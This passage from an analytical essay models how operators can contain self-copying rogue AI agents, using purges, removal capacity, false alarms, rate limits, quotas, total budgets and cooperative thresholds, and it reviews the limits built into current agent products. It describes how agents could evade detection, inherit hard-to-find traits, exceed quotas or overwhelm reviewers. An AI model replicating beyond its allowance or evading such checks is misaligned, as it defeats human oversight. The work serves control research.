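
The average detection probability at the start is 59.5 percent, far above the one-third that the basic model requires. The population falls for six periods, but the purge removes mostly the agents that are easy to find. By period 6 the average detection probability among the remaining agents has dropped to 32 percent, just below that threshold, and the population begins to grow. The operator may notice this late, because removals keep falling until period 10, when the population is almost twice its lowest level.

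The outcome depends heavily on whether copies inherit their parent's difficulty of being found. If every new copy instead has a 1 percent chance of being hard to find, whichever kind of parent it has, the long-run growth factor is about 0.91 and the whole population dies out (own calculation). An average over all agents does not show whether copies inherit this trait. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* therefore bases its threshold on the rate at which each type of session passes its state to each other type. An operator would similarly need to know which kinds of agent start which kinds, and how quickly it finds each kind.

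Slow purges have made surviving animals harder to remove. Bomford and O'Brien report that eradicating goats from Raoul Island, New Zealand, took 12 years. Goats that survived each yearly cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation also grew back, and with more food the remaining goats doubled their birth rate, so hunters had to remove twice the proportion of goats to keep the population falling. In the model's terms, d fell and c rose during the purge. The same could happen with agents if they keep a record of what led to earlier removals, or if removing some of them frees processing capacity for the rest.

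Better detection fixes this failure if it improves the search for the hard group. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.4 for the ten hard agents would make both groups shrink towards extinction, whereas raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 for the easy group would leave the hard group growing at 35 percent per period (own calculation).

### Limited removal capacity

In the basic model the operator can remove any number of agents in a period. Suppose instead that it can remove at most K, for example because someone has to review each case. A large population of N agents grows to N(1 + c) and then loses K. It shrinks only if the new copies, cN, number fewer than K, so there is a *population threshold*, a size below which numbers fall and above which they grow, at

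N = K/c

With 100 removals per period and c = 0.5, the threshold is 200 agents. A population that starts at 190 is gone after eight periods, while one that starts at 210 grows to about 456 (own calculation). The limit on removals causes this threshold, but agents that help each other can create one even when removals are unlimited.

As long as d is above the basic minimum, better detection does not change the threshold, because the operator already finds more agents at that point than it can remove. The operator can raise the threshold by hiring reviewers or automating removal, which increases K, or by slowing down copying, which lowers c.

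Above the threshold, growth also speeds up, because the same 100 removals are a shrinking share of the population. The population grows by 2 percent per period at 210 agents, 25 percent at 400 and 45 percent at 2,000 (own calculation). Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, found this pattern in simulations of about ten million people with a limit of 1,000 tests a day. When someone tested positive, their regular contacts were quarantined and tested. The outbreak died out if R₀ was below 2.5, but about half the population eventually caught the disease if R₀ was slightly higher. Without testing, the final size of the outbreak rose gradually once R₀ passed one.

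An operator near the limit therefore gets little warning. In the simulated outbreaks that escaped, the disease at first spread only slightly too fast to contain. Then people waiting for a test began to outnumber the tests, and growth became faster than exponential. Scarselli and colleagues see signs of the same acceleration in Italy's second wave of Covid-19, where cases surged as the share of positive tests rose. The evidence from Italy is weaker than the simulations, because official counts miss many infections when tests run short. For agents, the count of removals would stay at K, so the backlog of alerts is a better warning sign.

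A sudden influx from outside can also push a population over the threshold. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled a stable situation in a country like Germany and then added 4,000 infections, most of them within a week. The outbreak subsided if contact tracing could handle up to 718 observed cases a day, but grew out of control if the limit was 470. With the higher limit, the system could also absorb a single burst of 3,331 infections. When that burst recurred every three months, the third one overwhelmed the tracers because they had not fully recovered from the first two. An operator that sizes its review team for an average day takes a similar risk, since one badly worded instruction can start many agents at once.

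### A continuing supply of new agents

Purging cannot get rid of stray agents for good while authorised agents keep producing new ones, as in Cadotte's example. If I newcomers arrive per period after the search, the expected number of strays settles at

I/(1 − g)

when g is below one. With ten newcomers per period and c = 0.5, raising d from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers this number from 100 to 40, and raising it to 0.9 lowers it to 12. It can never be less than ten, because the operator has not yet searched for the newest arrivals. At d = 0.34, just above the required third, it is 1,000 (own calculation). Better detection thus lowers the level but cannot bring it to zero. If the supply grows by 10 percent per period, the number of strays eventually grows at that rate too, doubling about every seven periods, even with an excellent detector.

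Bomford and O'Brien note that 15 of California's 27 "successful" eradication programmes against insects targeted the same species, the oriental fruit fly. They also think it is probably impossible to eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets. Someone who runs thousands of authorised agents faces much the same problem. Removing stray agents helps, but lasting success depends on how many authorised agents go astray.

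Newcomers also use up removal capacity. With K removals and I newcomers per period, the population threshold falls from K/c to (K − I)/c. In the earlier example, 40 newcomers per period lower the threshold from 200 agents to 120, and with more than 100 newcomers per period the operator cannot contain a population of any size (own calculation).

When detection is short of capacity, a cut in supply can help much more than it first appears. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* (Malmberg and Britton, 2020) models 100 tracing teams that each need two days per case, so they can handle 50 cases a day. With 80 infected people arriving daily, an epidemic was practically certain. Cutting arrivals to 20 a day reduced the risk to almost nothing, because the teams were hardly ever all busy. The same cut made little difference if the teams had unlimited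 capacity, because effective tracing prevented an epidemic even without the cut and imperfect tracing only delayed one. The model leaves out cases that spread locally before tracing, which would take up more of the teams' time.

For agents, reducing supply means changing the authorised system in advance, for example by letting fewer agents start others. This resource limit makes purging more effective.

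### False alarms

In the cases so far, the operator has removed only agents it meant to remove. Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents are rogue and that the detector flags 60 percent of the rogue agents and 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the operator removes every flagged agent, it removes 60 rogue agents and 495 harmless ones, so 89 percent of removals are mistakes. For at least half of the removals to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about 0.6 percent of the harmless agents (own calculation).

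As rogue agents are removed, a larger share of the remaining removals are mistakes. When only ten rogue agents are left among 10,000, the detector flags six of them and about 500 harmless ones, so 99 percent of removals are mistakes (own calculation). The operator still has to continue, because a few survivors can start the whole population again. Bomford and O'Brien report that finding the last goat on Raoul Island, which covers less than 3,000 hectares, took 1,000 days of hunting. They also describe Britain's successful campaign against muskrats, in which the traps caught seven other animals, including otters and water voles, for every muskrat. People would probably not accept that mistake rate of 87.5 percent today.

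False alarms also use up review capacity. Suppose reviewers can act on 100 alerts per period and can't tell in advance which are genuine. With nearly 500 false alerts, each real alert has about a one-in-five chance of being among the 100, so the effective detection probability falls from 60 to about 12 percent. At c = 0.5, that is too low to contain even a single rogue agent. Without false alarms, the same reviewers could contain a population of up to 200 (own calculation).

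Better detection helps here if it means fewer false alarms. Lowering the alert threshold raises d but usually flags more harmless agents too. A second, independent check could reduce mistaken removals. If it confirms 95 percent of the flagged rogue agents and only 5 percent of the flagged harmless ones, the operator removes 57 rogue agents and about 25 harmless ones, and the share of removals that are mistakes falls from 89 to 30 percent (own calculation). The second check takes time, though, and L may already be close to its limit.

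Removing harmless agents along with rogue ones weakens the main argument for purging, which is that it leaves useful agents alone. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (2006) describes the same choice for diseases. Measures aimed at observed cases use resources efficiently but often fail to control the epidemic, while measures aimed at the whole population most likely control it but impose a heavy burden. An operator that removes eight harmless agents for every rogue one takes on some of that burden without containing the rogue agents as reliably.

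### HADES, a simulation of agents that purge each other

*A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death* (Olsen and Siegelmann, 2007) describes HADES, a simulation in which several of these problems appear together. HADES has no central operator. Up to 4,000 healthy agents live on a three-dimensional grid, keep some empty space around themselves and replace neighbours that die. Very rarely, all the rules that control an agent's copying, repair and death are damaged. The agent then becomes irregular, copying itself without regard to space and passing on the damage. If irregular agents take over completely, they can number 32,000.

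A healthy agent that senses an intruder in its space sends out a "Please Die" signal. Any agent that dies in response sends an "I Died" signal, which reaches twice as far and prompts its neighbours to die as well. An agent dies once it has received enough signals. Irregular agents cluster tightly near their relatives, so the second signal mostly reaches other irregular agents, and the effect is much like removing a parent and its copies together.

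Olsen and Siegelmann ran each version for 1,000 steps. In the best one, two signals of either kind were enough to make an agent die, and the run ended with 2,996 healthy agents and 89 irregular ones (2.88 percent of the total). Without the "I Died" signal, the irregular agents took over, reaching about 30,000. They also made up more than 97 percent of the final population when agents needed ten signals of one kind to die.

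Starting late had a similar effect to exceeding a population threshold:

| Irregular agents present when signalling began | Irregular share of all agents at the end |
|---|---|
| 500 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.8% |
| 25,000 | 96.4% |

At the two latest start times, signalling still killed most of the irregular agents, but by then hardly any healthy ones were left to recover. Olsen and Siegelmann conclude that the system cannot repair the damage from a long delay.

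Even the best version never removed every irregular agent. One likely reason is that healthy agents send the first signal only when something crowds them, so a small, isolated cluster of irregular agents triggers few signals. The healthy population didn't return to 4,000 either, which Olsen and Siegelmann attribute to random deaths, slow copying and the need for space. They suggest changes that might remove the last 2.88 percent, such as faster copying by healthy agents in thinly populated areas, but don't test them in this paper.

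Olsen and Siegelmann's simulation also favors purging, because they assume that irregular agents, which ignore every other rule, still count the signals and end themselves when they reach the limit. They call this remaining cooperation citizenship. If an irregular agent could ignore the signals and its copies inherited that ability, sending more signals would never remove them.

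## Limits set in advance: rates, quotas and total budgets

A limit set in advance does not depend on detecting agents, so late or uneven detection does not weaken it. Depending on what it counts, a limit can cap the number of agents running at once, cap the total number that can ever run, or only slow growth.

### Approving requests one at a time

A common safeguard is to require approval each time an agent asks to start another. *Reachability, Not Observation*, by Yoshiaki Takashita, models this check. If each agent makes b requests and each request is approved with probability p, an agent makes m = bp copies on average, so a family of agents can escape only if p is above 1/b. The paper tests this with simulations that count a family as escaped once it reaches 100,000 agents. With eight requests per agent, no family escaped at an approval rate of 11 percent (m = 0.9), but 21 percent of families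 escaped at a rate of 14 percent (m = 1.1). An operator could easily overlook that difference in approval rates. At m = 3, the families that escaped took a median of only 11 generations to do so.

Takashita concludes that denial is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first claim is wrong as stated, because denials keep p low. If the software approved all eight requests, m would be 8, and it would have to refuse 89 percent of them to bring m down to 0.9. No single refusal matters much, but further refusals remain useful below the threshold, because lowering m from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the expected size of the whole family from 10 agents to two (own calculation).

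The second half is right if the operator wants extinction to be certain, but refusals still make it more likely. With eight requests per agent, 97 percent of families escaped at m = 3, compared with 65 percent at m = 1.5.

In practice, the threshold also depends on b, the number of requests each agent makes, and the agents control that number. An approval rate of 10 percent contains agents that make eight requests each (m = 0.8) but not agents that make 50 (m = 5). The operator therefore has to limit the number of requests as well as the approval rate. The requests also have to be independent. If the software judges them by their wording and copies reuse their parent's wording, an average approval rate of 10 percent could mean that one family in ten gets every request approved. At eight requests per agent, that family has m = 8 (own calculation).

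The threshold of 1/b applies to *single-run agents*, which make their requests and then end. A *persistent agent* keeps running after it has made copies. If persistent agents make b requests per period and the approval rate is p, their number multiplies by 1 + bp each period, so it grows at any positive approval rate unless something removes them. With eight requests per period and 1 percent approved, the population grows by 8 percent per period and doubles in nine periods. It would shrink if a search removed more than 7.4 percent of agents per period. It would also shrink if each agent could run for only 12 periods, because an agent would then make only 0.96 copies on average (own calculation).

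Takashita also tested a cap on total activations, meaning the number of times agents in the family can start. At m = 2, the population escaped 90 percent of the time without a cap, and a cap of 4,096 activations stopped every escape. This follows from the definition of escape, because a family that can start only 4,096 agents cannot reach 100,000, whatever the approval rate. A cap of 90,000 would also have stopped every escape, so the simulation provides no evidence that 4,096 is a safe number. A family that doubles every generation reaches that cap in 12 generations (own calculation), and 4,096 agents may already be far more than the operator can tolerate. The advantage of the cap is that the operator can set it without knowing b or p.

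### Limits on the rate of copying

A rate limit restricts how many copies can start in a period. A limit shared by all agents turns exponential growth into linear growth, while a separate limit for each agent only slows exponential growth. For example, if each persistent agent may start one copy per hour, a single agent can become 16.8 million in a day. If the whole system may start ten copies per hour, at most 240 new agents can start in a day (own calculation).

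A shared rate limit also makes purging much easier. Suppose the agents can start at most R copies per period between them and the operator finds each agent with probability d. In the long run the expected population is then at most

R(1 − d)/d

With R = 10 and d = 0.2, that is 40 agents. The rate limit keeps the population bounded even when the search is poor. Without it, the same search could not stop a population with c = 0.5 from growing, since it would need to find more than a third of the agents each period (own calculation). Even with the limit, the agents may never die out, and the harm they do can keep accumulating.

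### Quotas, depth limits and total budgets

A *per-agent quota* gives every new agent its own allowance. A *total budget* is a single allowance that a founding agent shares with all its descendants. The two are easy to confuse because both can appear as the same number in a settings file.

Suppose every agent may start five helpers. If helpers can exist only three layers below the founder, the family can have at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 members. Without a depth limit there is no bound, because every new agent brings five more places with it. In general, with k helpers per agent and D layers, the maximum is

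1 + k + k² + … + kᴰ

| Helpers allowed per agent | One layer | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 20 | 21 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

(Own calculation, including the founder.)

A depth limit alone doesn't bound the total number of agents, since a founder with no quota could start a million helpers in the first layer. It does end a relay in which each agent starts one successor and then stops, because each successor adds a layer. A quota of one copy per agent would let that relay continue forever.

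The bound on the total also holds only if the quota counts every helper an agent has ever started. Many products count only helpers that are still running. An agent with a quota of five can then replace each helper as it finishes, so the table gives the maximum number of agents that can run at once, but not the total that can run over a month.

A total budget avoids these difficulties, as Telescript's shared allowance did. If a family of agents shares B units and each member uses at least u, the family can have at most B/u members, whether each agent makes one copy or the first agent makes them all. The budget also limits total harm if harm is proportional to what the agents use. The limit on numbers is weaker when agents are cheap, since a budget of $100 allows 10,000 agents that cost a cent each (own calculation).

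The operator can leave the budget in a common pool or have each parent agent divide its share among its helpers. Both arrangements give the same bound. In a common pool, a branch that multiplies quickly can use up what the others need. Dividing the budget protects the other branches, but an agent's unused share is wasted unless it goes back to the parent.

A budget that refills only limits spending per period. With $100 a day, a family of agents can go on indefinitely, and how many agents the money supports depends on which agents get it first. Mathematicians study this with *resource-dependent branching processes*, in which members need resources before they can reproduce. Suppose 100 units arrive each period, 50 agents need one unit each, ten others need ten units each, and any agent that doesn't get its full amount has to stop. If the system serves the smallest requests first, 55 agents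 continue. If it serves the largest first, only ten do (own calculation).

### Why a quota per machine can contain a worm

If every attempt to start a copy succeeds, a per-agent quota without a depth limit is nearly useless, because even a quota of two lets the population double every generation. A quota can work much better when most attempts fail, as they do for a worm that picks targets at random.

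Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, analysed a worm that tries random internet addresses. Only a small fraction p of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses belongs to vulnerable machines. If each infected machine can contact at most M different addresses, it infects at most Mp others on average, and the worm is certain to die out if M is at most 1/p. This is Takashita's threshold, except that the operator limits the number of attempts rather than the success rate, which is given.

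For Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 11,930 addresses per machine. For Slammer, with 120,000, it is 35,791. Sellke and colleagues calculated how far Code Red would spread from ten infected machines before dying out. With a quota of M = 10,000, there is a 99 percent chance that fewer than 360 machines, or 0.1 percent of those vulnerable, would ever become infected. There is a 95 percent chance of at most 150 infections with that quota, and of at most 27 with a quota of 5,000. In 1,000 simulated outbreaks with M = 10,000, the totals closely matched the predictions. One outbreak reached about 300 machines in total but never had more than 30 infected at the same time.

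The scheme counts the different addresses each machine contacts over a long cycle, perhaps a month. A machine that reaches its quota goes offline for a thorough check before it can return. At the end of the cycle, the scheme checks every machine and resets its counter to zero.

Few ordinary users would notice such a quota. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. They found that 97 percent of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a quota of 5,000 would not have interrupted any of them. The worm needs almost 12,000 attempts on average for each new infection. The scheme works mainly because normal use is so far below that number.

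The total number of addresses a machine can contact matters more than how fast it contacts them. An earlier defence allowed each machine to contact one new address per second, or 86,400 a day. At that rate, each machine infected with Code Red could still infect about seven others a day (own calculation). Under the quota, a slow worm takes longer to reach 10,000 addresses but still cannot go beyond them.

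Sellke and colleagues emphasise that they don't need to detect which machines are infected during the cycle, but they do need a reliable check when a machine reaches its quota and at the end of the cycle. An infected machine that passed the check would get another 10,000 attempts and in effect become a persistent agent. The infected population could then grow by about 84 percent per cycle (own calculation). The scheme is therefore a resource limit followed by a purge, and the limit determines when the purge happens.

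Three of its assumptions are hard to apply to software agents. The first is that every vulnerable machine has a quota. If 5 percent had none, each infected machine in that group would find another in the group about every 11 hours at six attempts per second, the rate in Sellke and colleagues' simulations (own calculation). The second is that the worm searches at random. If it searched where vulnerable machines were ten times as common, each infected machine would infect about eight others under the same quota. Sellke and colleagues left such worms for later work. An agent with a working spawning tool is the extreme case, because nearly every attempt succeeds. The third is that the worm can only take over existing machines, each with its own quota. An agent that starts another agent may create a new quota along with it.

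### Limits on places to run

Agents also need computers to run on. In the 2000s, researchers studied mobile agents, programs that move between computers, and tried to keep their number steady without a central controller. Gołębiewski, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2008) proposed a simple rule in *Self-stabilizing population of mobile agents*. In each round, every agent moves to a random computer. An agent that is alone there copies itself with probability p. If several agents meet, exactly one survives.

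When there are few agents, they rarely meet, so births exceed deaths. When there are many, meetings become common and deaths take over. On a network of n computers the numbers balance at roughly

2pn/(1 + p)

agents. With 1,000 computers and p = 0.25, a more exact equation gives 386, and the simulations averaged 385. With p = 0.1 it gives 178, against 180 in the simulations. The agents need no messages between computers, leave nothing behind on the computers they visit and never count the population.

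This limits the population's size but makes it harder to eliminate. Gołębiewski and colleagues wanted this resilience for one of their applications, monitoring agents that should survive even if an attacker takes over many of the computers. Suppose someone removes 90 percent of the 386 agents at once. The remaining 39 rarely meet, so the population grows by almost 25 percent per round at first and is back above half its old size after ten rounds (own calculation). To make it die out, the operator would have to keep finding more than about 20 percent of the agents every round, the same share as in the basic model without any limit on places, because the limit barely slows the growth of a small population.

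Peysakhov, Lass and colleagues (2005), in *An Ecological Approach to Agent Population Management*, studied the harder case of wireless networks, where computers move around and the number of places keeps changing. They proved that their ecology-inspired strategy is stable and confirmed this in experiments. Stability here again means keeping the number of agents at a desired level, so the strategy provides the second kind of containment (a bounded size) rather than extinction.

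In *Population stability*, Goldwasser, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2018) asked how far a population can regulate itself when an adversary interferes. Their agents all follow the rules. They can copy themselves or self-destruct, have very little memory and exchange three-bit messages with partners they meet at random. The adversary can see every agent's memory and can delete, insert or alter a limited number of agents each round.

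Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple scheme that fails, in which each agent guesses whether the population is too large and acts on its guess. This moves the population towards its target on average, but the correction is too weak to overcome random fluctuations. In their working protocol, agents take one of two colours, and the variation in colour depends on the population's size. Each agent samples a few colours, estimates the population's size from them, and then copies itself, self-destructs or does neither. Although each estimate is poor, together the agents keep the population within a chosen percentage of its target N for a very long time. The protocol tolerates slightly fewer than N^(1/4) changes per round, which is on the order of 30 for a target of a million agents (own calculation).

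The inserted agents may start in any state, but they must then follow the protocol. If they can ignore it and nothing can destroy them, stability is impossible, because even one of them can copy itself at every opportunity. Goldwasser and colleagues say that their protocol can be extended to agents that run malicious programs if agents can recognise a program different from their own and remove others they meet, and if something limits how often malicious agents copy themselves.

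The Xerox worm had the same weakness because its segments enforced their own size limit. A limit is more dependable if the system that runs the agents enforces it. A server with 100 slots can hold at most 100 agents, whether or not they cooperate, but this doesn't limit agents running on computers the operator doesn't control.

### Limits in current products

The main agent products limit how many helpers can run and how deeply they can nest, but few of their default settings cap the total.

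When a helper in Claude Code can't start because 20 are already running, the error message includes an instruction not to retry, according to Anthropic. A new attempt can succeed as soon as one of them finishes. If each job took ten minutes, one session could run 2,880 helpers in a day without exceeding the cap of 20 at a time (own calculation).

A user who runs Claude Code from a script can set something closer to a total budget. Anthropic's *CLI reference* describes a spending cap in dollars that includes what the helpers spend. Once spending reaches the cap, no new helpers can start, and Claude Code stops those still running in the background. The cap relies on an estimate that can differ from the bill, and spending can exceed the cap, so Anthropic advises leaving some headroom. The cap also doesn't count spending from earlier runs of the same conversation, so a conversation capped at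 $5 per run could cost about $50 over ten runs (own calculation). A separate option limits the number of turns, which is unlimited by default.

Claude Code can also write a script, called a workflow, that starts dozens to hundreds of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a setting called ultracode, in which Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task. This setting is exempt from the cap of 20. In June 2026, workflows were limited to 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, according to a summary by zby in *Ingest*. The limit of 1,000 caps the total for a run, but one request can lead to several workflows in a row.

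OpenClaw relies on quotas. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives defaults of five layers and five active children per agent, which allow 3,906 agents at once, including the main one. Users can raise the quota to 20 children per agent, which increases the maximum to nearly 3.4 million (own calculation). Few computers could run that many, so memory or money would probably run out before the quota was reached. Each agent that starts others also receives its own allowance for running them instead of sharing its parent's. On the other hand, a whole family of agents can be removed at once, because OpenClaw records which agent started which and cancels an agent's descendants along with it.

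Codex has the tightest defaults of the three, and in June 2026 it also started helpers only when the user explicitly asked for them, according to OpenAI. One experimental feature, which starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, comes close to limiting total running time. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives a default time limit of 1,800 seconds per worker, so a job with 1,000 rows can use at most 500 agent-hours (own calculation).

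| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 20 helpers running | Helpers at one time, with exceptions | Total number started |
| Claude Code: three layers | Generations | Number of helpers in each layer |
| Claude Code: optional spending cap | Spending in one scripted run, approximately | Later runs and interactive sessions |
| OpenClaw: five active children, five layers | 3,906 agents at one time | Total number started |
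| Codex: six open agents, one layer | Agents at one time, and generations | Total number started |

These companies probably chose their limits mainly to control cost and keep computers responsive, which may explain why most of the limits count running agents instead of all the agents ever started. Their motive doesn't make the limits less effective against unwanted copying.

### What limits cost

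Coding agents are hard to limit efficiently. *AgentCgroup* (2026) studied how they use a computer's processor and memory. The project's summary, eunomia-dev's *AgentCgroup*, covers 144 programming tasks that Claude Code did with two models.

Most of the time, an agent used about 185 megabytes of memory, but when it ran tests or installed software, its use could jump to two gigabytes or more for a second or two. In the most extreme task, the peak was 4,060 megabytes and the average 264, a ratio of 15.4, compared with two to three for ordinary web services. An operator who reserves enough memory for that task's peak wastes about 93 percent of it, but if the limit is set near the average, the system kills the agent at the first peak and destroys several minutes of work.

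A fixed reserve also greatly reduces the number of useful agents a machine can run. At four gigabytes each, 32 agents would fill a 128-gigabyte machine. If they all behaved like the agent in the extreme task, together they would use only about 8.4 gigabytes on average (own calculation).

The operator can't easily set the right limit by predicting what each agent needs. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent solved the problem differently each time. The amount of text a model produced barely correlated with peak memory. Agents also tended to repeat failed commands, and memory from earlier attempts sometimes accumulated, so an agent could later exceed a limit that was adequate at the start and be killed.

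The project instead slows an agent down or freezes it when memory runs short, and kills only the command causing the problem if killing is unavoidable. In one test, three agents needed a combined 1,233 megabytes but had only 1,100. The system killed one of them under ordinary limits, but all three finished with the new controller, and the most important one took only 2.8 percent longer. This evidence is promising but limited, because the test replayed recorded memory use at 50 times normal speed instead of running live agents, and *AgentCgroup* covers only one agent program and one set of tasks.

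For containment, these results favour a shared pool over a fixed quota for each agent. Short peaks rarely coincide, so a pool can be much smaller than the sum of the individual peaks and still limit what all the agents use together. The results also suggest pausing an agent when it reaches a limit, where possible. A paused agent cannot copy itself, and if it turns out to be harmless, it can continue where it left off. Almost no ordinary user came near the worm quota, but useful agents reach very high memory peaks themselves, so a tight memory limit would mostly hurt them.

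### Combining a cap with a purge

A cap keeps a population of agents small but doesn't remove it. A purge with limited capacity can't remove a large population, but it can remove one that a cap has kept small.

Suppose an operator can remove 100 agents per period, c = 0.5, and, for now, the search finds every agent. Without a cap, the operator loses control of any population above K/c = 200. If a cap limits the system to 180 agents and all 180 places are full, the agents have no room to copy. The operator removes 100 and leaves 80, which grow to 120. The second round of removals leaves 20, which grow to 30, and the third removes them all. Without the cap, clearing the same 180 agents would take six periods.

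A cap of 400 would be too high. The operator would remove 100 agents and leave 300, which would fill the 400 places again before the next search, and this would repeat forever. The size would stay bounded and the harm would not. The exact dividing line is 300 places, since 200 agents become 300 before the search begins. In general, the number of places has to be below

K(1 + c)/c

This is never less than K, so a cap no higher than the number of agents the operator can remove in one period works however fast the agents copy (own calculation). The operator can therefore choose a safe cap without knowing c.

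A small cap also helps when the search is unreliable. Suppose the operator has enough reviewers but finds each agent independently with probability only d, and the survivors copy themselves fast enough to reach the cap again before the next search. Without a cap, the agents would soon be out of control. With a cap of M agents, the search in each period has probability dᴹ of finding all of them at once.

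| Places | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 periods | 3 periods | 2 periods |
| 10 | 1,024 periods | 9 periods | 3 periods |
| 20 | about 1 million periods | 87 periods | 8 periods |

(Own calculation; average time until one search finds every agent.)

The agents are certain to die out in every case, but with 20 places and a detector that finds half of the agents, extinction would take far too long to be useful. Halving the number of places can help more than using a much better detector. The calculation assumes that detections are independent, and it fails completely if even one agent can never be detected.

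A total budget is useful as a backstop. If g is 0.975, a founder's family uses 40 agent-periods on average, but some families may by chance use many times that. A budget of 200 agent-periods would not affect most families but would cut off the largest. It would still apply if the detector failed completely.

A cap of 180 would still rule out a job like OpenAI's run of 10,000 agents. Under the formula, however, the safe cap rises as copying slows. If agents could make only one copy per 100 agents per period, an operator with 100 removals per period could allow about 10,000 places. Growing from 100 to 10,000 agents would then take 463 periods, or more than 19 days if a period is an hour (own calculation). An operator could avoid the wait by starting all 10,000 agents directly, since the copying limit applies only to copies that agents make themselves.

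## When agents cooperate: growth that depends on population size

The basic growth model assumes that the growth rate doesn't depend on the number of agents, but this may not hold for agents that pool their work. If a large group can obtain computing resources that a small group can't, it may grow even though a small group of the same agents would die out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka apply the idea to AI agents and derive a population threshold that results from cooperation, unlike the earlier threshold, which resulted from a shortage of reviewers.

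### Crawley and Tanaka's cooperative model

When agents act alone, numbers grow if the success rate of an attempt exceeds μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost during one attempt and κ is the average number that a success adds. In the cooperative version, all N agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ agents for each existing member, or κN in total. If an attempt takes time τ on average, the expected population changes at the rate

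τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows when the success rate p(N) is above μ/κ, the threshold Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. This condition has the same form as before, but the success rate now depends on the number of agents, N.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in which each further step multiplies the number of paths. They assume that searching one level deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved, and that N agents can explore N times as many paths as one. If every step offers two options, the group has to double to search one level deeper. The chance of failure therefore falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling:

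1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a group that somebody has tested, and p_ref is its success rate. The *collaboration gain*, β, determines how much each doubling helps. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents that succeed 10 percent of the time. Growth requires a success rate of 20 percent. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4 percent. Success rises to 12.2 percent with 32 agents and 18.3 percent with 256 (own calculation), and it reaches 20 percent at about 463. The laboratory could therefore correctly conclude that its 16 agents cannot sustain themselves, even though 500 could.

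### Purges and caps in the cooperative model

Suppose that a joint success doubles the population (κ = 1) and that all losses are removals by the operator. The threshold then depends on the share of agents it removes during each attempt:

| Share removed per attempt | Population threshold |
|---|---|
| 15% | 82 |
| 20% | 463 |
| 25% | 2,900 |
| 30% | 21,000 |

(Own calculation, with the other numbers from Crawley and Tanaka's example.)

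Raising removals from 20 to 25 percent makes the threshold more than six times as high. The effect is this large because extra agents help each other so little. If the collaboration gain were twice as large, the same increase in removals would raise the threshold only from 86 to 216 (own calculation).

A purge that starts late has to shrink the population, because growth that is only slowed speeds up again as the population gets larger. At a removal rate of 20 percent, a population of 2,000 agents grows by about 4 percent per attempt. Removing 22 percent halves that growth rate, but the threshold is then only 955, so the population keeps growing. Removing 25 percent raises the threshold above 2,000, and the population shrinks. If the operator waits for nine more attempts, the population will have passed 2,900 and removing 25 percent will no longer be enough (own calculation).

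The operator could instead remove many agents at once, then continue at the old removal rate. Removing 75 percent of the 2,000 leaves 500, which grow back. Removing 80 percent leaves 400, which on average keep shrinking. In the basic model, the survivors would multiply as fast as before the removal. Cooperating agents are easier to eliminate once few remain, although they are more dangerous in large numbers.

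A cap below the threshold keeps expected numbers falling even if detection doesn't improve, but it should be well below the threshold so that they fall quickly. A population that starts at a cap of 400 shrinks by only 0.4 percent per attempt at first and takes about 110 attempts to fall to 16, compared with 27 attempts from a cap of 100 (own calculation).

A cap also protects against the agents getting lucky, which matters more here than in the basic model because all the agents succeed or fail together. A group of 400 has almost a 20 percent chance of succeeding at its next attempt. Without a cap, a success would add 400 agents while the operator removed 80, leaving 720, far above the threshold. With a cap of 400, there would be no room for the new agents (own calculation).

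Other limits can weaken the cooperation itself. Crawley and Tanaka assume that every new agent brings its own resources, as it would under a per-agent quota. Under a total budget, each new agent leaves less for the others, so a larger group can't do more work overall. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) finds that with a fixed computing budget, extra agents can stop helping or make results worse. An operator could instead divide its agents into isolated groups. In the example, 1,000 agents working together would grow by about 2 percent per attempt, while ten separate groups of 100 would each shrink by about 4 percent (own calculation).

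### The assumptions behind the threshold

The assumption that a success adds κN agents makes sense if every member can use the opportunity it creates. It fails if a success yields a fixed amount, such as access to one computer. Suppose each success adds 50 agents, whatever the group's size. A group of 16 then gains five agents per attempt on average and loses about three, so it grows, but it levels off near 30. Even a group that always succeeded could not stay above 250 (own calculation). Small groups therefore grow and large ones shrink, the opposite of an Allee effect.

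Like the basic model, this one assumes that resources never become scarce, so a population above the threshold grows forever. In practice, scarcity would eventually stop the growth, but that helps an operator little if scarcity begins only at a million agents.

The share of agents removed may rise or fall with population size, rather than stay constant as assumed. Large groups send more messages, so they may be easier to notice. In the example, each doubling of the population raises the success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. If each doubling also raised the share removed by 2.2 points, the agents would never reach a size at which they grow. But if the operator can remove only 100 agents per attempt, it removes 5 percent of a population of 2,000, which would then grow by 19 percent per attempt instead of 4 percent (own calculation).

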